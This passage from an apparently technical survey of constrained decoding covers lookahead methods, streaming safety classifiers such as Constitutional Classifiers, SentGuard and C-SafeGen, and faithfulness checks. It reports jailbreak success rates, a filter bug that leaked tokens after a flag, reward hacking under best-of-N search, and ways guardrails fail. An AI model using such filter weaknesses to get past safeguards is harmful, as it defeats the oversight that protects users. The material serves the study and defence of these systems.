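The probability of the shared prefix affects both candidates equally, and neither has begun to write "snow", so those terms drop out of the comparison. With λ₂ = 0.5, the scores are

summer: log 0.40 + 0.5 × log 0.001 = −0.92 − 3.45 = −4.37

winter: log 0.25 + 0.5 × log 0.05 = −1.39 − 1.50 = −2.88

The decoder ranks "winter" first and repeats the procedure for the next token. If λ₂ were below about 0.12, "summer" would rank first. λ₂ therefore determines how much fluency the decoder trades for a better chance of meeting the constraint.

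An exact method would need the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraints, but the lookahead score covers only the next few tokens. If several required words are missing, it counts only the most probable one, so a candidate gets no extra credit for making a second one likely too. The method also searches for one high-scoring text rather than sampling from the restricted distribution.

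### What it achieved in 2021

Lu and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with required words. The table compares the earlier NeuroLogic with the version that adds greedy lookahead. Coverage is the percentage of required items that appear in the output, and BLEU measures overlap with human-written texts.

| Task | Coverage, no lookahead | Coverage, lookahead | BLEU, no lookahead | BLEU, lookahead |
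|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from given concepts | 96.7 | 97.1 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| Translation with prescribed terms | 95.1 | 95.8 | 26.5 | 26.7 |
| Descriptions of data tables | 97.6 | 100.0 | 47.6 | 49.2 |
| Questions from keywords | 90.6 | 100.0 | 11.2 | 14.7 |

Coverage rose most for questions, where the rules also prescribed the form of the opening words. In translation, lookahead made little difference overall. It raised coverage from 93.7% to 96.5% in sentences with two or more prescribed terms, but there were only 36 such sentences.

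In the first task, lookahead mainly improved the quality of the sentences. Given "cut", "piece", "use" and "wood", NeuroLogic wrote "Piece of wood used for cutting." With lookahead it wrote "A man cuts a piece of wood using a circular saw." On a three-point scale, human raters gave the output of GPT-2 with no training for the task an average of 2.50 without lookahead and 2.70 with it. A version of GPT-2 trained for the task reached at most 2.60 with lookahead.

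Lookahead also helped without constraints. For short stories, Lu and colleagues replaced the estimate for missing words with the probability of the continuation. Ratings rose from 2.32 to 2.63 with beam search and from 2.15 to 2.47 with sampling.

Performance on the concept task peaked at five to seven tokens of greedy lookahead and fell with longer lookahead. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of predicting text far in advance. As a single greedy path gets longer, it becomes less representative of what the decoder will write.

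These results come from GPT-2 and small translation models. Later models need less help with such tasks. In a 2024 test, Qwen1.5-7B included every required word in 85.7% of its sentences with only a prompt and greedy decoding.

### The cost of writing continuations

With 10 candidates at each step and 20 tokens of lookahead for each, a 100-token answer requires 10 × 20 × 100 = 20,000 extra tokens, or 200 for every token in the answer. A computer can process the 10 continuations in parallel, but it must generate the tokens within each one in sequence, so the reader would wait for 2,000 steps of lookahead in addition to the answer's 100 steps. Beam search requires even more tokens, because each prefix has its own candidates.

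Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues measured how much computation a more limited version of lookahead needs in *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (2024). This version takes the model's three most probable next tokens, extends each by three or five more tokens, and chooses the one whose continuation scores highest on a reward function. The reward is the share of required words present or, when the goal is harmless replies, a learned model's score. The method needed 8.6 to 9.0 runs of the language model per token with the three-token lookahead and 14.0 to 15.4 with the five-token lookahead, whereas greedy decoding needs one.

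To reduce this, Nakshatri and colleagues adapted speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up ordinary generation. A small draft model writes several tokens, and a large model then checks them all in a single run. This saves time because a language model can compute its probabilities for every position of an existing text at once, but can write new text only one token at a time. The adapted procedure has four steps:

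1. The draft model writes three or five tokens, which serve as both a proposal and a lookahead.
2. The large model checks them and accepts those before the first point at which it would have chosen a different token. The reward function scores the accepted part.
3. If the large model accepts enough of the draft and the reward is high enough, the program keeps all the accepted tokens and returns to step 1.
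4. If the large model accepts too little, it may write a token itself, which the program tests with a lookahead from the draft model. If that also fails, or if the reward for an accepted draft is too low, the program compares the large model's three best candidates, again using the draft model for the lookaheads.

Most of the savings come from step 3, where one run of the large model can yield several finished tokens. The following table gives the results with the smallest draft model for each large model. The middle columns show the percentage of outputs that contained every required word or that a separate safety detector classed as harmless.

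| Large model | Task | Greedy | Full lookahead | Speculative lookahead | Speedup over full lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | required words | 60.8 | 93.1 | 79.8 | 5.5× |
| OPT-13B | harmless replies | 80.3 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 12.2× |
| Bloomz-7.1B | required words | 88.3 | 96.4 | 92.5 | 3.5× |
| Bloomz-7.1B | harmless replies | 72.1 | 87.6 | 82.2 | 3.2× |
| Qwen1.5-7B | required words | 85.7 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 3.0× |
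| Qwen1.5-7B | harmless replies | 91.8 | 97.2 | 95.6 | 5.4× |

The faster method's constraint satisfaction was 1.6 to 13.3 percentage points lower, and it still took 1.2 to 4.3 times as long as greedy decoding. Nakshatri and colleagues calculated these speeds from the number of model runs and the relative speed of the two models. They left out the reward function because it took negligible time in their experiments. A slow check, such as a search for evidence, would change the result.

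A simpler alternative keeps the original procedure but uses the small model to generate all the lookaheads. With the same Qwen draft model, 97.3% of replies were harmless, about as many as with full lookahead, but the speedup was only 2.4×. The speculative method is therefore a better choice when speed matters more than a few percentage points of constraint satisfaction.

### Estimating the future without writing it

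Another approach replaces the provisional text with a calculation. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of language model. It moves at random among a fixed number of internal states, each with its own probabilities for the next word. Because the number of states is fixed, a program can add up the probabilities of all possible continuations exactly, without listing them.

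Take a model with two states, "cold" and "warm", which write "snow" with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01. After each word, the model stays in its state with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches. If one word remains, the chances of getting "snow" are 0.10 and 0.01. If two remain, they are

cold: 0.10 + 0.90 × (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.01) = 0.174

warm: 0.01 + 0.99 × (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10) = 0.038

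The program can repeat this calculation for any number of remaining words and store the results in advance. During generation, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the stored chance of success. If "winter" leads to the cold state and "summer" to the warm one, the products are 0.25 × 0.174 = 0.043 and 0.40 × 0.038 = 0.015, so "winter" becomes nearly three times as probable as "summer". If the simple model predicted the language model's continuations perfectly, this procedure would sample from the restricted distribution.

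In practice the simple model predicts poorly because it retains little of the prefix. After "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one", a standard hidden Markov model gave almost the same predictions. Yidou-Weng and colleagues therefore use the large model's internal representation of the prefix to estimate the simple model's current state. With this change, the predictions for the "coach" prefix shift towards words such as "season" and "game".

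When writing sentences from given concepts, the method satisfied 100% of the constraints, compared with 98.8% for A\*esque decoding, and raised BLEU from 28.2 to 32.1. In a separate test with GPT-2, it reduced the average toxicity score from 0.254 to 0.015 and took 1.14 times as long as ordinary decoding. A standard hidden Markov model already reached 0.016, so nearly all of the reduction in toxicity came from the exact calculation.

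The calculation works only if the predicate is simple enough. A program can track required words with a finite list of conditions, and the toxicity test combines a separate contribution from each token. A test for truth fits neither form, because truth depends on how the words of a sentence fit together and on facts outside the text.

*Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation* (Tu, Yavuz and colleagues, 2023) supports a wider range of constraints by using a language model to score, from the text so far, how well the continuation is likely to satisfy them. The decoder combines this score with the candidate's log-probability. The paper reports improvements on required keywords, toxicity and factual correctness in question answering. However, the scores were not very accurate on unfinished text, and some sentences contained all the required keywords but made no sense. For factual answers, the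 score also depends on the scoring model's knowledge of the subject and on any documents it receives.

Some safety filters shift the work of looking ahead from generation to training. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses sampled continuations to train a monitor to forecast harm, and *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) trains a probe on the model's internal activity to predict whether the finished reply will be safe.

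Lookahead has a different purpose in diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a text in any order rather than left to right. Their unfinished text has gaps, so an ordinary parser cannot tell whether it still fits a grammar. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) provisionally fills the gaps in several ways and accepts a proposed token if the parser can extend at least one of the resulting prefixes into valid text.

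### When the predicate is wrong

Lookahead improves the search for text that passes a test, but it cannot correct the test, so text that passes may still be of little use. In one example from Nakshatri and colleagues, a user asks where to dump old electronics, medical equipment, drugs and dead bodies. With speculative lookahead, Bloomz answers "No, I'm not." The reply is harmless but makes no sense as an answer.

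A wrong factual predicate can make the output worse than no filter. In the example of Australia's capital, 35% of the unfiltered texts are false. Suppose a faulty reference leads a developer to require the word "Sydney". The texts that pass have a combined probability of 0.54, and false texts account for 0.35 of that. A perfect lookahead would reproduce the restricted distribution exactly, so 65% of its texts would be false. A weak lookahead that often failed to meet the requirement would produce fewer false texts.

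A learned detector's errors are rarely so obvious, but a more thorough search has more chances to find them. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured this in robots. A program generated candidate actions, predicted their outcomes and chose the one with the highest predicted reward. In one group of safety tasks with a flawed predictor, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 reduced safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised safety violations from 10% to 18%.

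The researchers selected that group because it showed the effect strongly. Across all 60 cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with flawed predictors and to 49.8% with a perfect one. Violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with flawed predictors and to 4.5% with a perfect one. More search still helped on average, but with flawed predictors it produced just over half of the gain in safe completion and about a fifth of the reduction in violations that it produced with a perfect one.

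## Safety filters that stop or redraw a reply while it is being written

Safety filters rely on learned detectors because no parser can recognise harmful text. When a detector flags a passage, some filters end the reply, while others have the model redraw the passage, which may save a useful answer.

### Stopping at a threshold

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that the AI company Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the reply while the model writes it. The main concern was universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a model to answer nearly all the forbidden questions in a field.

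The classifiers learn from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In chemistry, for example, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. Language models write sample prompts and replies for each category, and developers train the classifiers on these. The classifiers learn from the permitted examples which sensitive-looking text to let through. If a new danger emerges, developers can edit the list and generate new examples.

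The output classifier is a language model with an added harmfulness score. After each new token, this score estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the program ends the reply. The classifier stores its intermediate results, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole reply for each token.

The program also has to act as soon as the classifier flags a reply. During testing, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag, which made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak.

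An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by human testers to find a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers and added many more permitted categories. They also reset the thresholds to catch the most jailbreak attempts while keeping false alarms on two public collections of prompts within fixed limits.

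The new version reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons from 86% to less than 5%. It required 23.7% more computation than the model alone. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

These results are for both classifiers together. A separate test of the prototype, on prompts from the human testers, gives some idea of what each one contributes. About 14% of the attempts succeeded with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with the output classifier added as well. The input classifier therefore stopped most of the attempts that safety training missed, and the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the rest.

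### How to score a harmless beginning

Each training example has one label for the whole reply, but the output classifier has to score every prefix. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain the problem this causes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Suppose two replies share a harmless opening, but only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the opening's score towards 0.5, because half of the examples that begin this way are labelled "harmful". That is the correct probability that the reply will turn harmful, but it is far too high as a score for the text so far. A filter with a threshold near 0.5 might therefore stop both replies before either contained anything harmful.

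Their solution gives some tokens more influence on training than others. If z_t is the classifier's raw score at token t, where higher means more harmful, the weight of that token is

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z_s / τ) over all tokens s in the reply).

The setting τ determines how much more weight high-scoring tokens get, and Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1. In a harmful reply of 100 tokens, for example, the first 50 might score −4 (a 2% probability of harm) and the last 50 might score +2 (88%). The first half would then get only 0.25% of the total weight, so the label "harmful" would barely affect how the classifier learns to score those tokens.

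If a harmless reply has 99 tokens that score −4 and one that scores +2, the single high score gets 80% of the weight, so training focuses on removing that false alarm. This suits a filter that halts replies, because one false alarm cuts off the rest of the reply.

Cunningham and colleagues also average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that an isolated high score has less effect. On a fixed set of past jailbreak attempts, weighting and averaging each reduced the share that succeeded, and using both reduced it most.

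The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by the Sing Team at the technology company Ant Group, points out that the scores used in this weighting are mostly noise early in training, so the formula can give extra weight to tokens that score high by chance. SingProbe starts with nearly equal weights and favours high-scoring tokens only once the scores differ clearly. The team also built a benchmark that tests whether a filter does not trigger during a harmless beginning and reacts promptly once harmful text appears.

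Other filters try to forecast whether a reply will become unsafe. According to the SingProbe report, the Qwen3Guard-Stream developers generate several continuations of each prefix and estimate the prefix's risk from the share that are unsafe. This takes far more computation than labelling whole replies. A filter trained this way can act before any harmful text exists, but it also stops replies that would have remained harmless. If 30% of a prefix's continuations are harmful, stopping there blocks seven harmless replies for every three harmful ones.

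### Making the check cheap

Running a classifier on every token of every reply takes a lot of computation. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation by using two stages. The first is a linear probe, which takes internal numbers the guarded model has already computed to write its reply, multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

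If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a larger classifier reads the conversation, and the program combines the two scores. The system can therefore tolerate many false alarms from the probe. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. The system therefore allowed about 99% of the traffic that the probe had passed on.

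The table compares this system with Anthropic's earlier designs. The "exchange" classifier evaluates the reply together with the prompt, while the older output classifier evaluated only the reply. A serious failure is a strategy that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Added computation, relative to the older design | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Serious failures per million test queries |
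|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The new system uses 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, which is the comparison Cunningham and colleagues emphasise, and about 29 times less than the older design. If the older design still added about 23.7% to the model's own computation, the new system would add less than 1%.

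Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own implementation of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the difference must come from something other than the probe and the two stages. Both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

The final system's rate in the last column is also uncertain because it is based on a single serious failure in about 198,000 queries. If failures occurred independently, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 28 per million, which includes the older design's rate. No tester found a strategy that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

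These tests cover weapons-related requests to particular Claude models, and stronger models may need better filters. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive described steps the company had taken to slow its own development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). One step was to pause the general release of new frontier models, the company's most capable, until its misuse classifiers improved. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

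SingProbe also reads the guarded model's internal values, and adds less than 0.5% overhead. It scores the user's intent, the safety of the reply and the risk of hallucination at every token. Its developers have released versions for 29 open models.

Separate guard models may also become faster. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that a chip built around one small model could return a safety verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times as fast as a current high-end graphics processor. Their company, Exstill, has not yet made the chip, so the estimate comes from simulated circuits.

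### Checking a sentence before the reader sees it

A filter that detects harmful text only after the model has written it can still keep it from the reader by holding back each sentence until it passes a check. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this without making the reader wait after every sentence. While the language model writes the second sentence into a hidden buffer, SentGuard checks the first. If the first passes, it appears on the screen, and SentGuard checks the second while the model writes the third. As long as checking a sentence takes less time than writing one, the reader notices a delay only at the start.

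Yu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on 62,000 complete and partial conversations. For unsafe replies, they ended many of the partial versions near the first sentence with unsafe content, so that the model would learn where a reply becomes unsafe. Each example is labelled "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". An operator can choose whether "uncertain" stops the reply or only leads to further checks.

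Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences. It wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point. For four of those sets, the table compares SentGuard with the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, which checks every token. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | SentGuard: unsafe replies caught within two sentences | SentGuard: safe replies flagged | Qwen3Guard-Stream: unsafe replies caught within two sentences | Qwen3Guard-Stream: safe replies flagged |
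|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5 | 7.9 | 76.6 | 10.8 |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3 | 15.2 | 92.0 | 15.3 |
| XSTest | 92.3 | 4.6 | 89.7 | 3.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7 | 4.5 | 52.8 | 4.0 |

On all four sets, SentGuard catches more unsafe replies early, with a similar or lower rate of false alarms. The advantage is small on XSTest and very large on WildGuardTest. The comparison does not isolate the effect of checking by sentence, because the two detectors were also trained on different data.

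The measure of early detection counts any alarm in the first two sentences of an unsafe reply as a success, even if the harmful part comes later. The detector also receives the user's request, so it can score well by flagging replies to suspicious requests. Some early alarms may therefore be predictions of harm, and predicting harm causes false alarms when the reply turns out to be safe.

A false-alarm rate of 7.41% would be far too high for a general chat service. If one reply in 1,000 were unsafe, SentGuard would correctly flag about 90 of every 100,000 replies and wrongly flag about 7,400, so only about 1.2% of its alarms would be justified. The test sets contain many sensitive requests, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary conversation would probably be lower. Even so, a detector with such error rates is better suited to a first stage, where an alarm leads to a closer check.

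An alarm can also trigger a correction. The SingProbe report describes using the scores to guide constrained decoding. In a medical version, the scores switch on an intervention only for passages that seem risky.

### Redrawing one claim at a time

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, use backtracking to replace unsafe passages. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes until it reaches the end of a claim. The program recognises this point when a full stop or a new line becomes probable enough as the next token, provided that the claim has reached a minimum length.
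2. A guardrail, which is a separate detector, reads the prompt and the reply so far. It gives scores to categories such as "safe" and "violence".
3. If "safe" does not beat the highest harmful category by more than a set margin, the program deletes the latest claim and has the model draw it again.
4. If redrawing goes on for too long, the program alters the model's stored internal state, for example by adding random noise, to produce more varied drafts.

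If a claim scores 0.80 for "safe" and 0.15 for "violence", the difference is 0.65, so it passes if the required margin is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. In the experiments, larger margins lowered the measured risk and made it more consistent.

Kang and colleagues compared C-SafeGen with best-of-ten, in which the model writes ten complete replies and the program returns the one the guardrail rates safest. Best-of-ten took more than 40 seconds per request. C-SafeGen took about 7 seconds, or less than 5 when the guardrail stored its calculations for claims it had already approved. C-SafeGen also had a lower average risk. Best-of-ten has to return one of its ten replies even if all are unsafe, whereas C-SafeGen can keep redrawing. The experiments measured risk and running time, but not whether the replies were useful.

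### What the certificate guarantees

C-SafeGen comes with a statistical certificate, an upper bound on risk that holds with a chosen level of confidence. To compute it, the operator runs the complete system on a set of calibration prompts. The risk of each reply is

risk = 1 − (the guardrail's score for "safe"),

which lies between 0 and 1. The certificate uses the average of these risks and the number of replies to bound the average risk on future prompts.

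The simplest case is 300 calibration replies with a measured risk of zero. If each future reply had a 1% chance of being fully unsafe, the probability of seeing 300 safe replies in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. An average risk above 1% would therefore be an unlikely explanation for the result. For the general case, Kang and colleagues compute two bounds and use the lower one. With zero measured risk, the lower bound is

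1 − δ^(1/N),

where N is the number of replies and δ is the permitted chance of error. With N = 300 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.99%. Ten times as many replies would reduce it to about 0.1%. If the 300 replies had an average measured risk of 5%, the bound would be about 8.3%.

Trying several settings and choosing the safest requires a stricter calculation, because one of them may look safe by luck. Kang and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error among the settings. With ten settings, a 5% chance becomes 0.5% for each, and the certified bound on risk after 300 replies with zero risk rises from 0.99% for a single setting to 1.75%.

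The theorem's proof bounds only the average risk across replies, although its formula appears to bound the risk of each individual reply. With an average risk of 1%, one reply in every hundred could still be entirely unsafe.

The guardrail also defines the risk that the certificate bounds. Suppose 15 of the 300 calibration replies are harmful, but the guardrail gives all of them a risk of zero. The certificate's bound is still 0.99%, although 5% of the replies were harmful. This is a particular concern when the same guardrail controls the redrawing, because the program redraws until a reply passes the guardrail. An operator could avoid the problem by having people label the calibration replies, so that the same formula bounds the rate of harm as those people judge it.

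The guarantee also no longer holds when new kinds of query appear, because it assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. If the average risk is 1% on familiar prompts and 30% on a new kind, and the new kind makes up a tenth of the traffic, the overall risk rises to 3.9%. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and the dependence on the guardrail. Within those limits, the certificate soundly accounts for the chance that a small test gave a lucky result.

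### Redrawing changes which replies survive

Kang and colleagues also state (Theorem 3) that redrawing claim by claim reproduces the restricted distribution. The theorem applies to the version without the added noise. It assumes that any reply with an unsafe prefix is unsafe, and that at least one safe reply exists.

A small example meets these conditions and contradicts the theorem. Suppose every reply has two claims, and the model is equally likely to open with claim A or claim B. Both openings are safe. The second claim is safe 90% of the time after A and 10% after B. The guardrail makes no mistakes.

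| Opening claim | Model's probability | Chance of a safe second claim | Share in the restricted distribution | Share under claim-by-claim redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Before filtering, safe replies that open with A have a total probability of 0.45, and those that open with B have 0.05, so the restricted distribution favours A by 9 to 1. The redrawing program accepts either opening and never redraws it. It then needs an average of 1.1 draws to find a safe second claim after A, and 10 after B. Because it eventually finds one in both cases, the two openings remain equally common.

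The error in the proof lies in how it adds up the redraws. Let v be the probability that the model draws a particular safe claim, and u the probability that it draws an unsafe one. The program may accept the safe claim on the first draw, or after one rejection, or after two, and so on. The total probability is

v + uv + u²v + … = v / (1 − u).

The proof multiplies every term by an extra 1 − u, which makes the total v. It then divides the probability of the whole reply by the overall chance of passing, without showing that the algorithm does this. For a reply that opens with A, where u is 0.1, the correct calculation is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.9 = 0.5. The proof's version gives 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9, which is the share in the restricted distribution, not what the program produces. The program rescales probabilities separately at each claim, so it causes the same kind of distortion as a grammar mask.

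If the guardrail were perfect, the distortion would change only the mix of replies, and every reply would still be safe. When the guardrail is imperfect, the distortion can also make replies less safe. Suppose the guardrail misses 5% of unsafe second claims and rejects no safe ones. After opening A, 0.6% of the accepted second claims are unsafe. After opening B, 31% are unsafe because the program redraws so often. The two openings remain equally common, so about 15.8% of all finished replies are unsafe. If the program instead discarded the whole reply after each rejection and started again, the figure would be 4.8%, because it would drop most of the replies that open with B.

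Starting again also requires generating fewer claims in this example, an average of 3.8 per finished reply compared with 5.0 for claim-by-claim redrawing. In long replies, redrawing single claims usually requires generating less text, as in the earlier calculation with ten sentences. A compromise would be to return to an earlier claim after several rejections, which suggest that the opening is leading the model towards unsafe text. The same reasoning applies to programs that redraw sentences to reduce factual errors.

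### Harm that no efficient filter can recognise

Better training and more careful redrawing can reduce a filter's errors, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that in some situations no efficient output filter can tell harmful replies from harmless ones. "Efficient" means that the filter's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The result holds even if such a filter uses more computing time than the language model.

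Roughly, the theorem states that for any language model, a second model exists whose outputs are harmful under some definition of harm, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. The second model takes about as long to run as the first, so it cannot be identified by a slow response.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a long calculation, however it is organised. Cryptographers consider this assumption plausible but have not proved it. The theorem also allows the second model and the definition of harm to be specially constructed, so it shows that no efficient filter can work for every possible model and every kind of harm. It does not show that filters fail on the models and harms people encounter now, and it sets no minimum error rate for ordinary use.

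Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether a text is harmful. They are harder to build when the harm depends on consequences that are hard to work out. One of their examples is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics. Each sentence might look reasonable, and the harm might become apparent only after someone analysed the whole plan.

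They conclude more broadly that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The theorem supports this only in the sense that such filters cannot guarantee the safety of an arbitrary, untrusted model. It does not rule out external filters that substantially reduce known kinds of harm, as Anthropic's did in testing. It also does not cover filters with access to a model's internal workings, such as the probes in Anthropic's newer system and SingProbe, but that is no evidence that they would succeed where external filters fail.

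## Checking each step against a source text: faithful summaries and KCTS

Faithfulness is easier to check than harm, because the check needs only the source and the text the model has written from it. The usual predicate is entailment. A source entails a sentence if a reader who trusts the source would conclude that the sentence is true. Suppose a news article reports a fire in Portland. It entails "There was a fire in Portland", contradicts "The fire was in Seattle" and leaves open "The fire started at 2 a.m." An entailment predicate accepts the first sentence and rejects the other two, even if the fire did start at 2 a.m.

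In practice the predicate is a detector, a language model trained on pairs of texts labelled by whether the first entails the second. It estimates the probability that a source supports a new sentence. Most detectors learned from complete sentences, so they judge unfinished ones poorly. The methods below differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

### Ranking finished summaries and scoring lookaheads

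Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) avoid checking unfinished text in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*. They tested two methods on BART, a model with 406 million parameters, using two collections of news articles, XSum and CNN/DM. XSum is harder because more than 70% of its reference summaries contain details that the article does not support, and a model trained on them learns to add such details too.

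The first method is ranking. Beam search with ten prefixes ends with ten complete summaries, and the program returns the one with the best faithfulness score instead of the most probable one. The score combines four automatic measures, with weights fitted to human judgments:

- FactCC is a classifier trained on artificially corrupted sentences.
- DAE tests whether the source supports the grammatical relations between a sentence's words.
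- QuestEval compares the answers that the summary and the source give to the same questions.
- BS-Fact measures how closely the summary's words match the source in meaning.

The second method adapts the lookahead of NeuroLogic A\*esque. For each of the five most probable next tokens, the model provisionally writes the rest of the summary, and the program scores the result with BS-Fact, which is quick to compute:

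score = log P(text so far) + w × (faithfulness of the completed summary).

The weight w was 25 for CNN/DM and 55 for XSum.

Completing the summary before scoring it reduced errors more than scoring only the unfinished text. With greedy decoding on XSum, DAE detected errors in 65.4% of summaries with no check, 64.1% when the program scored only the unfinished text, and 60.5% when it scored the completed summary.

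Paid raters then judged summaries of 200 articles from each collection. The figures are percentages of summaries.

| Decoding | XSum: no error | XSum: major error | CNN/DM: no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32.0 | 55.0 | 81.5 |
| Greedy | 45.0 | 43.0 | 92.5 |
| Beam search | 43.5 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Beam search with ranking | 49.5 | 36.5 | 98.5 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5 | 31.5 | 98.5 |

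On XSum, lookahead raised the share of error-free summaries by 13 percentage points over beam search, which is unlikely to be chance with 200 articles. Ranking raised it by 6 points, which could be chance. On CNN/DM, almost all of the beam search summaries were already error-free, and each method added only one more.

A summary can become more faithful by leaving things out or by copying from the article. Omission does not explain these gains, since raters who compared five summaries of each article found the lookahead versions the most informative. Copying may explain a little, since on XSum the share of faithful summaries rose by 30% relative to beam search while a measure of how far the wording departs from the article fell by 7%.

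Greedy decoding took 0.39 seconds per summary, ranking 0.77 and lookahead 3.00. To recover the speed, Wan and colleagues trained another copy of the model on summaries produced with lookahead. With greedy decoding, this copy took 0.49 seconds and kept a little over half of the reduction in DAE errors.

### Training a classifier to find the first unsupported word

Knowledge-Constrained Tree Search, or *KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023), uses a classifier trained to score unfinished text directly, without provisional summaries.

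The hard part is labelling the training examples. Suppose the source states that Canberra is Australia's capital, and a reply begins "The capital is Sydney, a large port". The reply as a whole is unsupported, but "The capital is" contains no error. FUDGE, a method Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, trains its classifier on texts cut at random points and gives each fragment the label of the whole text, so "The capital is" would count as unsupported. Anthropic's output classifiers had the same problem with harmless openings.

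The KCTS classifier, called RIPA, learns from replies whose tokens are labeled 1 until the first unsupported token, and 0 from there on. In the example, "The capital is" gets 1, and "Sydney" and everything after it get 0. The later words get 0 even if they are true, because the text already contains an error.

Choi and colleagues created artificial errors because marking these points by hand would have been expensive. In 10,000 dialogue examples, they paired a genuine reply with an unrelated source and labelled every token 0. In another 8,832, they cut a genuine reply at a random point, had a model continue it from an unrelated source, and labelled only the continuation 0. They set the model's temperature to 1.4 to encourage mistakes. They also used 20,000 genuine examples.

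These labels are imperfect because a continuation can begin with several harmless words or happen to agree with the right source. An automatic evaluator scored the replies for groundedness, meaning faithfulness to the supplied source. The genuine dialogue replies averaged 0.95 and the partly invented ones 0.63.

### From reweighting to tree search

During generation, FUDGE multiplies each candidate token's probability by a classifier's estimate that the finished text will have the desired quality. Suppose that after "The capital is" the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.60 and "Canberra" 0.30, and the classifier scores them 0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0.12 and 0.27, so "Canberra" now ranks above "Sydney".

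FUDGE commits to a token after one estimate for each candidate. KCTS first explores what might follow, using Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from programs that play Go. Possible continuations form a tree in which each branch is a token. For every token it writes, the program runs 50 simulations, each with four steps:

1. Starting from the current text, the program moves down the tree. At each branching point it takes the token with the highest value of

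   average support + c × P(token) × √N / (1 + n),

   where n is the number of earlier simulations that passed through the token, N is the number that passed through the branching point, and c is 3.
2. When it reaches the end of a branch, it adds the model's 50 most probable next tokens.
3. RIPA scores the text up to the end of that branch.
4. The program updates the average support of every token on the path.

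After the last simulation, the program writes the token that the most simulations passed through and begins again from there.

The formula's first term favours tokens that have led to supported text, and its second favours probable tokens that the search has rarely tried. After one simulation through each city, "Sydney" scores 0.2 + 3 × 0.60 × √2/2 = 1.47 and "Canberra" scores 0.9 + 3 × 0.30 × √2/2 = 1.54, so the next simulation goes to "Canberra". If the support scores stayed the same, about 36 of the 50 simulations would go there. If the continuations of "Canberra" turned out to be unsupported, its average would fall and more simulations would go to "Sydney" or another token, a correction that FUDGE does not make.

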